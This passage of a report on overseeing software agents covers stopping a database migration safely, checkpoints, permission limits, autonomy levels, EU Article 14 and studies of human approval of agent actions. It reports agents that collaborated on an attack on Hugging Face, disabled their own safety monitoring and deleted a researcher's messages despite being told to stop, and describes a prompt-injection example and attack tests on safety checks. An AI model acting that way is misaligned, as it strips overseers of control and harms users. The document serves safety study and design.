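The formula also assumes that incidents happen independently, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in that experiment. If there were 35,000, then 2% of them worked together on a single attack. If a million tasks ran in groups of 1,000, and the agents in each group could influence one another, the tasks might count as only 1,000 independent trials.

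Engineers who test self-driving cars already have an alternative to simple totals in coverage-driven verification, in which they list the situations that matter and measure how many of them the tests have reached. The Foretellix CTO Blog, whose author helped originate the method and spent decades verifying chips and self-driving cars, applies that experience to OpenAI's July incident reports. For an agent, the list could include an impossible task, a blocked website and a password left in plain view. All three appear in OpenAI's published cases, and a million routine tasks might include very few such situations.

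### New tools and new versions

Agents have an advantage over cars because they build up experience quickly. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and exceed their permissions once in every 100,000 tasks, or ten times a day. If an update doubled the rate, the company would expect 20 incidents a day, which the old version would reach by chance on only about one day in 300. The company could have strong evidence within a day that the update had made its agents worse, but not if it took two months to find the incidents.

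The developer can also give the old and new versions the same tasks in a test environment before release, which is much harder to arrange with traffic. This works well for mistakes the developer already knows about but, like a fixed driving test, is less informative about situations that are not in the test.

An agent's record with its existing tools is weak evidence of how it will perform with new ones. If a code-repair agent gains the ability to make payments, it has no record with payments, however many programs it has repaired. Even its record on code may no longer apply, because it might now buy a software license where it would previously have asked. Waymo's school-bus defect likewise occurred only when two functions were combined.

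Software agents also change in more ways than a robotaxi does. The developer may replace the model, the customer may rewrite the instructions or grant new permissions, and the websites the agent uses may change without either of them knowing. A model version number records only the first of these changes. An analyst would need to know the model, instructions, tools and permissions for both incidents and successful tasks to decide which past tasks still count as evidence.

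New York's RAISE Act requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI. That list leaves out the agent's version, tools and permissions. NHTSA's form, by contrast, collects the version of the automation and whether the vehicle was within its operating domain. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and could try to use it to ask for the missing details.

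## Failure modes and human override for software agents

A robotaxi in trouble can pull over and reach a minimal risk condition, and a drone that loses its link can land. A company can stop a software agent faster than either by ending the program, but this may leave the agent's work half done, which can be worse than if the agent had never started.

A company might use an agent to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one in 80 batches of 500. For each batch, the agent copies the records, deletes the originals and emails the customers a new login link. During batch 37, an employee notices that phone numbers are losing their last digit and presses stop.

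At that point 18,000 customers are only in the new database and 21,500 are only in the old one. Nobody is sure about the other 500. The billing program still reads the old database, so that night it will skip at least 18,000 people.

### What a stop leaves behind

The agent had sent batch 37 to the new database but hadn't received a reply. A missing reply can mean that the request failed, succeeded or is still in progress, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily cancel a request that another system has already accepted.

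If the employee checks the new database and finds 320 of the 500 records, the other 180 could be missing or just late. Resending the whole batch could create 320 duplicates, but skipping it could leave 180 customers' records only in the old database, which the company is about to switch off.

Some databases avoid the duplicates by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring any later request with the same key. But the keys expire, so a retry that is safe at noon may create duplicates the next day.

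Zhu and colleagues tested recovery from this kind of failure in simulation. A planning program and three simpler programs each completed 28 of 37 tasks and could show from the available evidence that the result was correct. Two locally run language models did much worse with the evidence alone, completing 9 of 58 trials, but they completed 30 of 58 when the planner also recommended each next step. The planner had a list of every way the simulated services might behave. A company rarely knows that much about someone else's database, so recovery is probably harder in practice.

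Human takeover could also be slower for this migration than for a car. A driver already knows how to drive and usually responds within seconds in takeover experiments. The employee who takes over the migration must first work out which records are where, which could take hours.

An agent can also lose contact with its supervisor, for example when it needs approval at 2 a.m. and nobody answers. Like a drone that loses its link, it needs a plan for this. Waiting is not always safe, because the billing program may start at 3 a.m.

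### How to make a stop safe

The simplest protection is for the agent to copy and check all 40,000 records before anyone deletes an original. The old database then stays complete and in use, so an employee can stop the agent at any point in the copying without losing any customer's record. The agent will, however, have to recopy any records that change in the meantime.

**Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved record of finished work from which the agent can resume. If the agent saves one after every batch, it can restart at batch 37. Without one, it might start over and email 18,000 customers twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, lists duplicated actions after a restart among these agents' typical failures.

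**Reversible actions.** To undo a task, the company needs a way to reverse each step. It can delete a copy of a record, and it can restore a deleted record if it has a backup. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can unsend an email. The company can only send a second one to correct the first.

Research on software agents rarely covers how to undo an agent's actions. Only 27 of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey, about 6%, describe any way to roll back. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes a method for reversing unwanted effects, but it could not study such effects on one benchmark because all the benchmark's tasks only read data.

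**Permission limits.** The company can let the agent read the old database and write to the new one, but not delete anything. The database should enforce this limit, so that deletions are blocked even if the agent ignores its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting." It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

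A cap can limit how much money an agent spends or how many actions it takes. Suppose an agent is migrating the records of 40,000 customers at 10,000 an hour. If an employee takes half an hour to notice a mistake, it affects 5,000 customers. A cap of 1,000 records an hour would reduce that to 500, but the migration would take 40 hours instead of four.

**Automatic expiry of access.** The company can issue the agent a login that expires at 6 a.m., so that a forgotten agent can't keep acting for weeks. Zhu and colleagues note that some services check permission when they accept a request, and others when they carry it out. With the first kind, a deletion accepted at 5:59 could still go through at 6:02.

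Spending caps and expiring access are meant to contain failures, but they can also cause them by stopping an agent partway through its work. An agent needs enough time, money and access in reserve to finish or undo its current batch, just as a drone keeps enough battery in reserve to land.

A developer could test this much as the FAA has drone makers test a lost link. The developer would stop the agent at the worst moment, such as between copying a batch and recording it as finished, and then count the customer records. No general U.S. federal rule requires such a test.

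### Failures that transport rules do not foresee

Software agents can fail in at least three ways that have no close equivalent in the FAA's drone tests.

An agent receives its orders as text, and it also reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material. For example, a customer could write in the "notes" field of their own record that the agent should send the whole customer list to an outside address. A stop button is little help if a person presses it after the agent has sent the list.

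*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results of tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Anthropic models running with an automatic safety check, while 42 (5.8%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check.

The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and all 720 attacks failed. If the attempts were independent, the zero-failure formula used for crash records would put the true success rate below 0.42%, but if repeats of a scenario nearly always give the same result, the limit is closer to 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, while a real attacker would tune them against the current one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that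 any such check could catch a malicious software package that looks like a routine download.

**Many agents acting together.** Suppose a second agent is correcting addresses in the new database while the first moves records into it. If the company undoes the migration by restoring yesterday's copy, it also erases the second agent's corrections. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labeling every change with the task that caused it, so that a company can reverse one agent's work without undoing the others'. The labels would also cover helpers that an agent starts, since stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop its helpers. Agents meant to work separately can also start to cooperate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

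An agent trying to finish a task may treat a permission check as an error to get around. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This differs from a mechanical failure such as a broken drone motor, which makes the drone harder to control but doesn't react to the pilot's attempts to regain control.

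Testing before release may miss such behavior. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a long-running model earlier that year because the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company restored limited access after it added tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action and gave users more control.

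The stop control, logs and permissions for the migration should be on systems that the agent can't change. The employee's stop button should cut off the agent's database login, not send the agent a message. A refusal should also cover any other command that has the same effect, so if the employee refuses to let the agent delete batch 37, the agent shouldn't look for another way to delete it.

### Autonomy levels for agents

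*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role. The levels have no legal force, although *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has adopted them. The last column below, a rough comparison with the SAE scale, is not part of the proposal.

| Level and user's role | In the migration | Closest SAE level |
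|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The employee plans and runs the migration, and asks the agent for help with single steps | 1 or 2 |
| 2, collaborator | They divide the batches between them, and the employee can take over the agent's share | no close match |
| 3, consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. The employee can pause it and request changes | no close match |
| 4, approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential | 3 |
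| 5, observer | The employee can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | 4 or 5 |

The same level number can mean different things in this scheme and in SAE's. A Level 4 agent in this scheme still turns to a person when it gets stuck, while a Level 4 robotaxi does not. The user of a Level 3 agent may also have no direct way to take control, which a driver at SAE Level 3 has. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) offers a scale closer to SAE's, in which a Level 3 agent works alone in some conditions and may ask a human to take over.

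The two scales also differ in what they measure. SAE's levels describe what a driving feature can do, while Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent can be at Level 1 if its developer makes it wait for orders, and a simple one that does arithmetic without supervision can be at Level 5. Their Level 5 requires an off-switch but doesn't define what state the agent should leave its work in when it is switched off, and they list the switch's design as an open question.

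Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent gained a new tool or moved to a new environment. Many agents let users turn off approval requests, so a certificate would be of little use unless it covered the most autonomous setting available.

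### What Article 14 requires

The EU has written human override into law, though the rule does not apply yet. European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the AI Act's provision on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems. It requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

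- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The safeguards must match the system's risk, context and autonomy. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the organization that uses it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

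Under the amendments published on EUR-Lex, Article 14 will start to apply with the EU's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The phrase "in a safe state" requires more than an off-switch. If Article 14 covered the database migration, a button that ended the program but left 500 customers unaccounted for would probably not be enough. But moving customer records is not in itself a high-risk use, so most agents that do ordinary office work will fall outside the article. Article 14 also doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene, or how often people must catch mistakes in a test.

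### How closely people supervise agents

The largest body of data on everyday supervision comes from a company that sells agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

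Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but most interruptions don't show that a user caught a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The study also covered 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified each action separately, so it could rate each of 80 batch deletions as minor even if together they emptied a database.

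People think they review agents' permission requests more carefully than their behavior suggests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic reported in an August announcement that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

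A controlled study in the same announcement is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. But the testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. People guarding their own customer database would probably refuse more of the commands, but they would have to refuse several times as many to match the check.

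Yan's experiment gives a less bleak picture of human review. It had 113 participants with no professional software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. Yan compared three designs:

| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% |
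| A model approves some actions and sends the rest to the user | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

In the second design, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. In the third, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. The results for this group are a little less certain because Yan recruited some of its members later.

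Some approvals were reasonable, because one of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow. People who had to review each action blocked about 68% of the other six.

Yan's participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers partly because they had only 18 decisions to make, each described in plain language. The wording of an approval prompt can obscure what the user is authorizing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, and in 80, the user had switched on automatic approval.

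### Human approval or automatic limits

One view is that a person should approve every consequential action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the large agent platforms have moved in this direction by building agents that can pause, present the decision to a person and continue only after recording an explicit answer. A person may also know things that automatic checks don't cover, for instance that the company's lawyers need the old customer records for a court case.

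The opposing view is that people can't keep up, so developers should test automatic limits and rely on those. If the migration agent asked permission to copy, delete and email for each of its 80 batches, the employee would face 240 prompts. Answering them at ten seconds each would take 40 minutes, and by the end the employee would probably be clicking without reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modeled this problem and found that sending more decisions to a tiring reviewer can make the outcome less safe. It did not test the model on people.

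Anthropic argues for automatic checks but reports that its own check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the controlled study. In separate tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check still missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it. The same check runs for many customers, so an attacker who finds a gap can use it against all of them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

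Willison agrees that asking people for constant approval fails, but he would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Restricting access is the better starting point because an agent without permission to delete records can't delete them, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so. Classifiers are more useful for actions that the agent must be allowed to take but could misuse.

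The evidence supports setting firm limits on routine work and asking humans to decide only in the few cases where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones.

Even rare, clear prompts would not make people reliable. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make and still approved many unrequested actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep reviewers alert, such as planting known errors to see whether they notice, rotating them between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

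For the migration, an employee could approve the plan at the start and the deletion of the old database at the end, and the agent would be unable to delete anything in between. The figures in the final request should come from the databases, not from the agent's summary. If they show 40,000 customers in the old database, 39,820 in the new one and a backup that expires in 30 days, the employee has a good reason to refuse.
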